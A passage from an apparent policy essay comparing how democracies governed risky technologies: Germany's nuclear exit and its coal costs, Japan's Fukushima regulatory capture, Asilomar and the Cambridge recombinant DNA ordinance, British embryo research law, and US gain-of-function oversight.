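Merkel's decision to close Germany's reactors after the Fukushima accident looks like pandering, although she said the accident had changed her own view of the risk. Her government also took advice from two commissions. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical experts, found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power cuts. An ethics commission that included clergy and social scientists recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Both could be right, since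 a plant may be safer than Fukushima and still carry a risk that people don't want to bear. In June 2011 parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, the government kept the last three open until 15 April 2023.

### What replaced the reactors?

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate what Germany lost by closing more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict how much each source of electricity would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, then compared this with what each produced after the closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the missing nuclear power.

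Burning more coal puts more fine particles into the air, which cause heart and lung disease. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a Toulouse School of Economics summary of a study, estimates 1,100 extra deaths a year in Germany and 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. It values each life at $7.9 million, so the deaths cost about $8.7 billion a year, nearly five times the $1.8 billion cost of the carbon dioxide. The published study puts the total cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths.

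The money figure therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. At €2 million per death, 1,100 deaths would cost €2.2 billion. The number of deaths is also an estimate, based on the measured relationship between pollution and mortality across large populations, because doctors cannot identify which patients died from the extra coal smoke. The estimate is too low because it leaves out people in neighbouring countries.

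The result also depends on what Germany would otherwise have built. If the closures pushed the country to build wind and solar farms sooner, a comparison that assumes the same amount of renewable power with or without them will exaggerate the damage. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn*, which defends the policy, argues that investment in renewables did speed up and helped make them cheaper worldwide. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, assumes almost the opposite, with coal replacing 98 per cent of the lost power, and attributes about 19,200 early deaths to the closures. Jarvis and colleagues fall between these positions on deaths. Their hourly data are good evidence of which existing plants filled the gap, but are less useful for judging what investors would have built over a decade.

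### Three replies from the phase-out's defenders

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a policymaker would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. The world has had two very severe power-plant accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation, or about one every 10,000 years. On a rough calculation, ten equally dangerous German reactors would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of such an accident each year. Even if the accident cost €500 billion, the expected cost would be €0.5 billion a year, well below the lower estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year.

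The defenders' first reply is that an average is the wrong measure. People near a reactor, like the town in the earlier example of two plans with the same death toll, face a small chance of losing everything at once, and no insurer will fully cover that loss. German operators had to show that they could pay €2.5 billion in damages, a small part of what a severe accident might cost. People may reasonably pay extra to avoid such a disaster. But they would have to want to avoid it very strongly to accept about 1,100 deaths a year in exchange, and they could have prevented more deaths by closing coal plants first.

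Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and Germany still has no site for storing it permanently. Politicians chose a salt dome at Gorleben in 1977, but the agency now responsible for the search ruled it out on geological grounds in 2020. The waste problem is a good reason to hesitate before building reactors, but a weaker reason to close ones that already work, since the country needs a store for the existing waste either way.

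The best of the three replies is that Germans consented to the phase-out. After Fukushima, 82 per cent supported it, according to a survey cited in *German energy transition*, and their representatives voted for it by a huge majority. The French never got such a choice. But in an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent of Germans thought closing the last plants was wrong. People can consent only to risks they know about. Those who feared reactors had a strong voice in German politics, while those who would die from coal smoke could not organise because nobody knew who they would be.

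Neither side can easily reverse Germany's nuclear exit now. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called it a mistake, but his coalition includes the Social Democrats and demolition is under way at the closed plants.

### Japan: the warning that stayed inside

Japan's nuclear safety agency, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Outsiders who found problems got little help. In 2000 an inspector told the government that TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had hidden damage to a reactor there. Officials gave TEPCO his name, and the public didn't hear about the cover-up until 2002.

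The tsunami warnings also stayed among a few people. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts said that a great tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off northeastern Japan. In 2008 TEPCO received a calculation that such a tsunami could reach up to 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the matter further and did not build a higher wall. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of roughly that height flooded the emergency generators.

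Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. It held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed evacuees and plant workers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. It published its findings in 2012 in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. The commission concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*. It also found regulatory capture, meaning that the nuclear regulator, NISA, had come to serve the industry it was supposed to regulate.

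NISA, the regulator, depended on TEPCO for information about the company's plants. A new safety rule would imply that existing reactors had not been safe enough, which could alarm nearby towns and help opponents who were suing to close the reactors. Both TEPCO and NISA therefore had a reason to avoid looking closely for safety problems. This complicates the case for outside challenge, because fear of lawsuits was one reason TEPCO resisted new rules. Outside challenge seems to help most when critics can see the evidence and a company cannot defeat them simply by staying quiet.

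The commission blamed organisations more than the competence of particular people, and the courts have not held individuals criminally responsible. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives.

### A regulator that argues in public

Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reports that the commission asked for closer monitoring of power companies, clear requirements for a new regulator and independent investigations. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it sits under the environment ministry instead of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The NRA broadcasts its meetings and can make existing plants meet new standards.

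Commissioners at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) sometimes disagree in public. In 2023 the government wanted to let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting the time they had spent shut down. The NRA approved the related safety rules by four votes to one, and the government's plan went ahead. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari, who cast the dissenting vote, explained his objection publicly.

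In 2024 the NRA also refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. In January 2026 the utility Chubu Electric admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data that understated the danger to its Hamaoka plant, and the NRA halted its review of the plant. The problem surfaced after a tip from outside, so even an independent regulator depends on people willing to report what a company hides.

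TEPCO restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant the same month, its first restart since the disaster. It had needed both safety approval and political consent, which came from different bodies. The governor of Niigata prefecture had asked the local assembly for its backing before the restart.

### Would different politics have changed the outcome?

The German case suggests that open conflict can lead to the more harmful choice. In Japan, freedom from outside pressure let a company ignore a danger it knew about. But France was just as closed and has avoided a disaster like Japan's, and the conflict in Germany also had benefits. Works in Progress reports that when French and German companies designed a reactor together, they followed stricter German standards that required a fourth emergency cooling system. The extra system also made the reactor harder to build, and the one at Flamanville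 ran 12 years late.

The three countries differed in too many other ways for their politics to explain the results. France had little fossil fuel of its own, while Germany had plenty of coal and powerful unions that wanted to keep mining it. Japan has far more large earthquakes and tsunamis than either. Public attitudes may be a result of the programmes as well as a cause, since cheap power and local payments won French reactors many supporters.

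France's safety record is too short to establish how safe its reactors are. They have run for roughly 2,000 years in total. At the worldwide rate of one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years, France would have had about an 82 per cent chance of having none. If its reactors had been three times as dangerous, the chance would still have been about 55 per cent.

Comparisons within Japan are more useful, because all the plants had the same regulator. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. So regulatory capture did not force a company to be careless. At Tokai, further south, the owner raised a wall around the cooling pumps after the local prefecture published its own tsunami forecast in 2007. The 2011 wave was higher than the old wall but lower than the new one. Water got in through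 an unfinished section and disabled one pump, but the others kept the reactor cool.

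## Was genetic engineering brought under control by scientists or by the public?

In the early 1970s, a biologist could splice genes at an ordinary laboratory bench in the middle of a city without the neighbours noticing, which a company building a nuclear reactor could not do. The technique, recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different organisms and copies it inside a living cell, usually a bacterium. No regulator was responsible for it, and the people who most wanted to use it were also best placed to slow it down.

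### Eleven biologists ask for a pause

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford University to ask why he planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

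By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Worried colleagues went to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work of this kind, to consider setting up an advisory committee. They admitted that they were acting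 on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

In 1939 Leo Szilard failed to persuade physicists to hold back their papers. Berg's group went further and asked laboratories to halt the experiments themselves, and as far as anyone can tell, they all did. It probably helped that the pause had an end in sight and that the group was giving up experiments of its own.

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. It had 155 participants, 21 of them journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Most of the rest were scientists who were using the technique, planned to use it or knew something about its hazards. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, mentions a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. Science for the People, a left-wing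 group of scientists who wanted the public to take part in the decision, sent an open letter but no delegate. One of its members, Jonathan King, thought a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

In a show of hands, a large majority of the participants agreed that most of the research could restart if each experiment had safeguards to match its risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which the organisers redrafted afterwards, describes four levels of physical protection, ranging from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to airlocks, showers on the way out and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Scientists would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. They would still put off some experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

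The NIH turned this into official guidelines, released on 23 June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 and the weakened bacteria from EK1 to EK3. At the EK2 level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 could survive a one-litre spill. The NIH could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over a company that spent its own money.

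### The questions Asilomar left out

David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of biological weapons. He thought recombinant DNA might be the most powerful technology yet for making them, but said that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". One of the meeting's working groups had asked for an international treaty against military use. In the final session, the group's members tried to add a version of this request to the conference statement, but the organisers resisted because some participants considered it a philosophical question about the freedom to do research. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme using the technique.

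The organisers also left out the genetic engineering of humans. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that they had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". This seems to have influenced what people argued about for years. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, finds that after Asilomar the American press wrote less about whether anyone should engineer humans and more about leaks, regulation and who should be in charge.

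There were practical reasons to keep the agenda narrow, since the meeting lasted only four days and the participants knew much more about bacteria than about arms control. But the organisers had another motive for acting quickly. Berg later recalled that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, treats this remark as evidence that Asilomar was partly an attempt to win trust.

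### Cambridge holds a hearing

The public debate came anyway. In February 1976 Harvard University placed a small classified notice in a newspaper about renovating a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The university wanted a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level, for work with recombinant DNA, but the notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came to the meeting it announced. But some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan, and scientists worried about it invited a city councillor to listen. In June a local weekly ran a cover story about biohazards at Harvard.

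Mayor Alfred Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci also had serious reasons for concern. His voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long complained that nobody considered their health when choosing sites for factories, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

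He opened an evening hearing the day the NIH released its guidelines. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he told the audience. He told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). He also warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. At a second hearing in July, the council voted five to four for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported.

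The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He explained his choice of members in a letter to the councillors (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. A board of biologists seemed no better to him, because the dispute had started among biologists and he doubted he could find any without a settled view. He chose local residents instead, including a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a businessman who had been mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infections. One member, the academic Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People, so the board was not entirely free of prior views.

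The board met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their experiments to people who had never done one. The members agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead with more protection than the NIH required. They wrote in their report that such decisions should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

The council turned their recommendations into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance himself, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory and added several rules of its own:

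- Every institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its internal safety committee had to include a technician and an outside member whom the city had approved.
- All P3 experiments had to use EK2 bacteria or safer ones.
- Scientists had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to check whether any were living in laboratory workers' intestines.
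- A city biohazards committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories.
- Experiments more dangerous than P3 with EK2 were forbidden.

Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, which was small even then. The more serious threat was that the city's health commissioner could close a laboratory.

Some scientists were angry. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city did not allow experiments he wanted to do, even though the NIH did. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. The city's health commissioner was unmoved and suggested that if safe enough organisms did not exist, the rules were a reason to create them.

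### How the strictest city became Genetown

The ordinance nearly disappeared when Cambridge repealed it by mistake in 1978 and the committee that enforced it ran short of members. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, found the error in 1980 while looking for a site and asked the city to revive the rules.

Biogen had begun by avoiding regulation. Walter Gilbert, one of its founders, had gone to a British biological warfare laboratory to do gene-cloning work that he feared Cambridge's rules would delay. But Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives noticed that the neighbouring towns had not yet debated recombinant DNA. Genetics Institute, another young company, found this out when it tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance on the subject. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and one local politician asked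 how residents were supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company gave up, opened in Boston after another dispute and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

In 1981 the council voted eight to one, with Vellucci against, to extend its rules to commercial production. Companies had to pay towards inspections and workers' health checks. Biogen accepted this but refused a full public review of its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. It got an annual inspection instead. The next year a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and Biogen's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer officials' questions. The company still got its pilot plant, and no residents came to the hearings to oppose it.

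Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, many of which the biotechnology industry had lobbied for. According to Scheffler, banks wanted proof that local opposition would not shut a laboratory halfway through a loan.

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, also credit the ordinance with anchoring the industry in Cambridge. Its contribution is hard to judge, because companies would have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway, and biotechnology also grew quickly around San Francisco, where some firms moved to avoid regulation. At the least, the strict rule did not drive the industry out of Cambridge.

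The companies partly valued the end of politics. The city argued in public for eight months and then handed routine decisions to a small committee, and most residents stopped paying attention. Vellucci changed too. Before one vote he privately told the head of Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in Cambridge. Citizens could still change the rules through the council, but they had less protection against the officials who applied them. In a 1980s case about toxic chemicals, the state's highest court held that local health authorities did not have to give reasons for a regulation.

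### Who deserves the credit?

The usual account credits scientists with bringing genetic engineering under control. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, legislators proposed various controls, none became law, and the scientific community regulated itself. This account is right that Congress considered several bills and passed none, but it is wrong about Cambridge.

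The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue nearly the opposite in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They describe the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a much larger process, and list other places where citizens made their own rules, from Ann Arbor in Michigan to San Diego. This seems to understate the biologists' role. Biologists noticed the danger, stopped work and designed the system of matching safeguards to risk, which makes up most of the Cambridge ordinance. But the citizens did three things the scientists had not. They made the rules enforceable by law, applied them to companies outside the NIH's authority, and gave people living near a laboratory a way to object.

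Neither group can claim to have prevented a disaster, because the danger turned out to be small. Experiments soon reassured most biologists, the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, and nobody has traced a public health emergency to the technique. If recombinant DNA had been as dangerous as some people feared in 1974, Asilomar would have faced a much harder test. A pause that has to last for decades holds up more research and gives more people a reason to break it.

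Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha call Asilomar a poor model for governing gene editing in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They object that the scientists chose which risks counted and then met a standard they had set themselves. The scientists considered microbes escaping from a laboratory but said little about crops that companies would release on purpose, which became the subject of a bitter fight in Europe in the 1990s. Hurlbut adds in other work that people remember Asilomar as proof that science moves first and law lags behind, which lets scientists declare when a technology is ready for public discussion.

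The obvious reply is that in 1974 hardly anyone else knew there was anything to discuss. Without the moratorium letter, Vellucci might never have heard of recombinant DNA. This defends scientists who raise the alarm, but it does not give them any special right to decide what happens next. The Cambridge board does not fully satisfy the critics either, because it set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its remit. Its citizens therefore considered much the same narrow question as the scientists and answered it a little more strictly.

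An informal agreement can easily be broken, as later happened with gene editing. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make genetically edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

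In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists, and this time they included biological weapons in the programme. Participants also discussed the use of AI in biology and organisms designed to live outside the laboratory, where physical containment is impossible. They considered mirror life too, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The participants produced separate appeals instead of a single set of rules. Inviting a broader group answers some of the criticism of 1975, but the organisers still chose who attended, and the participants had no power to make laws.

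### Britain votes on the embryo

Research on human embryos raises the kind of question that both Asilomar and Cambridge avoided. People object to it because they think an embryo has a moral claim to protection, not because the laboratory endangers its neighbours. Experiments cannot settle whether an embryo has that claim.

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what the law should allow. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the biologist Anne McLaren. The Warnock report of 1984 recommended letting scientists study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority. A line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about 15 days and marks where the body will form. Until about then an embryo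 can split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual.

The committee set its 14-day limit at a convenient point in the embryo's development, but biological evidence could not show that an embryo matters more on day 15 than on day 13. Warnock was open about this. She thought that people disagreed about the right principles but wanted some limit, and that a number of days was easy to enforce. Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The committee printed their objections in its report.

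Parliament then took six years to act. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, that would have banned the research. It failed only because opponents used up the time available. In the meantime doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body, and patients and researchers campaigned to change politicians' minds. When the government introduced its own bill, it offered two versions of the central clause, one allowing research and one forbidding it, and the parties let their members vote as they wished. In April 1990, days after doctors announced that they had used embryo testing to help couples avoid passing on genetic disease, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

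The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or to do research on one without a licence. It listed the purposes for which the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority could grant a licence. Doctors and embryo researchers could sit on the authority, but they could not chair it or form a majority.

The same division of labour worked for mitochondrial donation in 2015. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in that DNA can cause severe disease. Doctors can move the parents' genetic material into an egg or embryo that has a donor's healthy mitochondria. The child then inherits DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's DNA on to her own children. The authority consulted the public and had experts review the science several times, but it had no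 power to permit the technique. The House of Commons approved it by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and doctors there reported eight births in July 2025.

Accountability was weaker after the vote. The public learned of the first births in 2023, and only because a newspaper made a freedom of information request. The clinic and the authority had to protect families' privacy, but they could probably have published just the number of births sooner.

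### America argues about the money

The United States could have followed a similar path. In 1979 a federal ethics board concluded that research on IVF embryos was acceptable in principle, and it too suggested a limit of 14 days. Federal rules allowed government money to go only to projects the board had approved. The Carter administration let the board lapse in 1980, and no later president replaced it. As a result, the government funded no such research for more than a decade, and nobody had to vote for that outcome or defend it.

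Congress removed the requirement in 1993, and an NIH panel recommended funding some embryo research the next year. President Clinton, a Democrat, refused to pay for creating embryos for study. Republicans then won control of Congress, and in 1996 two of them attached the Dickey–Wicker Amendment to the health budget. It forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year since.

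The ban covers only federal money. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, with funding from a company called Geron, became the first scientist to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. The political dispute then shifted to these cells. George W. Bush restricted funding for research on them in 2001 and vetoed two bills that would have loosened his policy. Barack Obama removed the restriction in 2009. Some prominent Republicans who opposed abortion supported stem cell research, but a laboratory's funding could still depend on who won the last presidential election. California's voters approved $3 billion of state money in 2004 to get around this problem.

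| What somebody wants to do | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Study embryos for three weeks in a private laboratory | A crime | No federal law against it, though some states forbid it |
| Get public money to make stem cells from donated embryos | Possible, with a licence | No federal money, though some states pay |
| Offer mitochondrial donation | Needs a licensed clinic and approval for each patient | Since December 2015, Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering it |
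| Change the rules | Persuade Parliament | Persuade Congress, the president or a state, depending on the rule |

In a country that disagrees deeply about embryos, the American arrangement may be fair, because it spares objectors from paying for research they think is wrong while leaving other people free to do it. But it gives neither side much control. People who believe that destroying an embryo is killing have only stopped the government from paying for it, and people who support the research but want limits have no national body to ask for them. A dispute over funding would be an even worse way to govern a technology that could hurt bystanders, because private money could still pay for the dangerous research.

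### What Parliament kept for itself

In Britain, Parliament decided the moral question and wrote the answer into the Act, and the authority decides whether a particular laboratory or clinic complies. Scientists who want to do more than the Act allows have to go back to Parliament, as they did in 2001 to extend the permitted purposes to stem cell research, and again in 2015. This is delegation in the sense Dahl accepted, because the public's representatives can take the power back. Elected politicians also voted on the value judgement itself, with their names on record, which often doesn't happen when power is delegated. They had free votes, which helped to keep a fierce disagreement from becoming a contest between parties.

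Britain had some advantages that other countries may not have. A government there usually controls the Commons and can find time for a difficult bill, and religious opposition to embryo research never took over a major party. The 14-day limit was also easy for scientists to accept, because no laboratory came close to it until 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. The limit then began to block experiments that researchers could actually do. In November 2024 the authority proposed extending it to 28 days, which only Parliament can do.

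## What happened when research on dangerous pathogens became a party issue?

British MPs settled the rules on embryo research in free votes, and the parties never lined up against each other. American politicians might have dealt in the same way with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new ability or improve an existing one. Most of this research is harmless. The dispute is over the small part that could make a virus or bacterium spread more easily or kill more people, which researchers do partly to learn what might arise naturally. For about a decade, until Covid-19, scientists and officials argued over it among themselves.

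### Two papers about bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper about a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The NIH had paid for both projects. That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board, a panel made up mostly of scientists, asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

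Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012. The next month a World Health Organization meeting, attended mainly by flu specialists, recommended publishing both papers in full. In March the advisory board saw revised versions, changed its mind and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the NIH had given the board a one-sided briefing. Both papers came out within three months.

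Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the researchers ended their pause in January 2013 and that the government issued new rules for work on such viruses a month later. Governments had some part in this, since the Dutch authorities made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish. But the researchers had most of the say over when to resume their work, as they had at Asilomar.

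In October 2014, after a series of unrelated safety failures at its own laboratories, the US government went further and paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions telling them which projects it thought the pause covered. The Research Service could not establish with certainty which of those projects stopped. Scientists disagreed bitterly about the pause, but not along party lines. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, led calls for tighter control, and many virologists opposed him.

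### Reviewers without names

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, set up a review process. It worked like this:

1. The agency considering a grant decided whether scientists could "reasonably anticipate" that the work would create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
2. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a panel at HHS.
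3. The panel weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency.
4. The agency decided whether to pay for the work, and on what conditions.

HHS did not name the panel's members or publish their reasons. In early 2019 the public learned from a news report in *Science* that the panel had cleared two bird flu projects. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

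The process was weakest at its first step, because the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether it needed closer review. Japan had a similar arrangement before the Fukushima accident, when the ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed its regulator. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the test allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. The biosecurity board also found wide gaps and said that privately funded work went largely unseen, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Outsiders could not tell whether the panel saw so few projects because few were dangerous or because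 agencies referred so few.

### A virus from Wuhan

The NIH had also been funding research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where Covid-19 first appeared. It reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review covered this work. Critics think both should have applied. Defenders reply that the work did not make a virus more transmissible. The Congressional Research Service sets out both positions without choosing between them. The argument would have been easier to settle if an outside body had made the decision at the time and published its reasons.

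In February 2020 a group of scientists condemned in The Lancet "conspiracy theories" that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. In April President Trump said he had seen evidence that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. For a year or so, many people treated the question of its origin as a test of whether someone supported Trump or science. In 2021 other scientists called in the journal Science for a proper investigation of both possibilities. By then the Republican senator Rand Paul was accusing Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, which Fauci denied. "Gain-of-function" had changed from a specialist's term into an accusation, and anyone who proposed new rules for laboratories now seemed to be taking a position on who had caused the pandemic.

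In December 2024 the two parties on a House of Representatives subcommittee published separate reports. The Republican majority concluded that the virus that causes COVID-19 had probably escaped in a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic minority thought an accident and a natural origin both remained plausible.

Voters divided too, though less neatly. In a Politico–Harvard poll in mid-2021, 59 per cent of Republicans and 52 per cent of Democrats thought the virus had leaked from a laboratory. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023, 85 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats thought it was definitely or probably true that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. The two polls worded the question differently, so they show only roughly how much the gap grew. In both, about half of Democrats agreed with the supposedly Republican view. Neither question was about how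 to regulate research, and a voter could blame an animal market for Covid-19 and still want the strict rules that Lipsitch had wanted since the bird flu papers.

Trust in scientists shows a similar pattern. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85 per cent in April 2020 to 66 per cent in late 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 91 to 88 per cent. The origin dispute may have contributed, but so did arguments over lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

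### One set of rules replaces another

The Biden administration tried to repair the 2017 process. In a 2022 draft, its biosecurity advisers proposed extending oversight beyond pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect, because Covid-19 had killed millions despite its low fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The final rules came out in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes them to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan research, and notes that they were narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch gave them an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Funding agencies kept the power to decide which experiments needed the toughest review.

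The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace them. The order also cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and required agencies to suspend such work elsewhere until the new policy was ready. At the signing Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, said the public could now say "no, don't take this risk".

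Within two days of the order, the NIH stopped considering new grants for this kind of research, and in July it suspended 40 existing projects. Even people who had campaigned for the order thought the agency had picked the wrong ones. According to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Hardly any concerned viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, accused NIH staff who handled virus grants of defeating the order by not reporting the most obvious cases.

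The 2 September deadline passed without a policy. The NIH had hired two critics of the research as advisers, but by then the government had dismissed them. One of them, the geneticist Bryce Nickels, told Britschgi that officials had been fighting over "how much does the public get to see" and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

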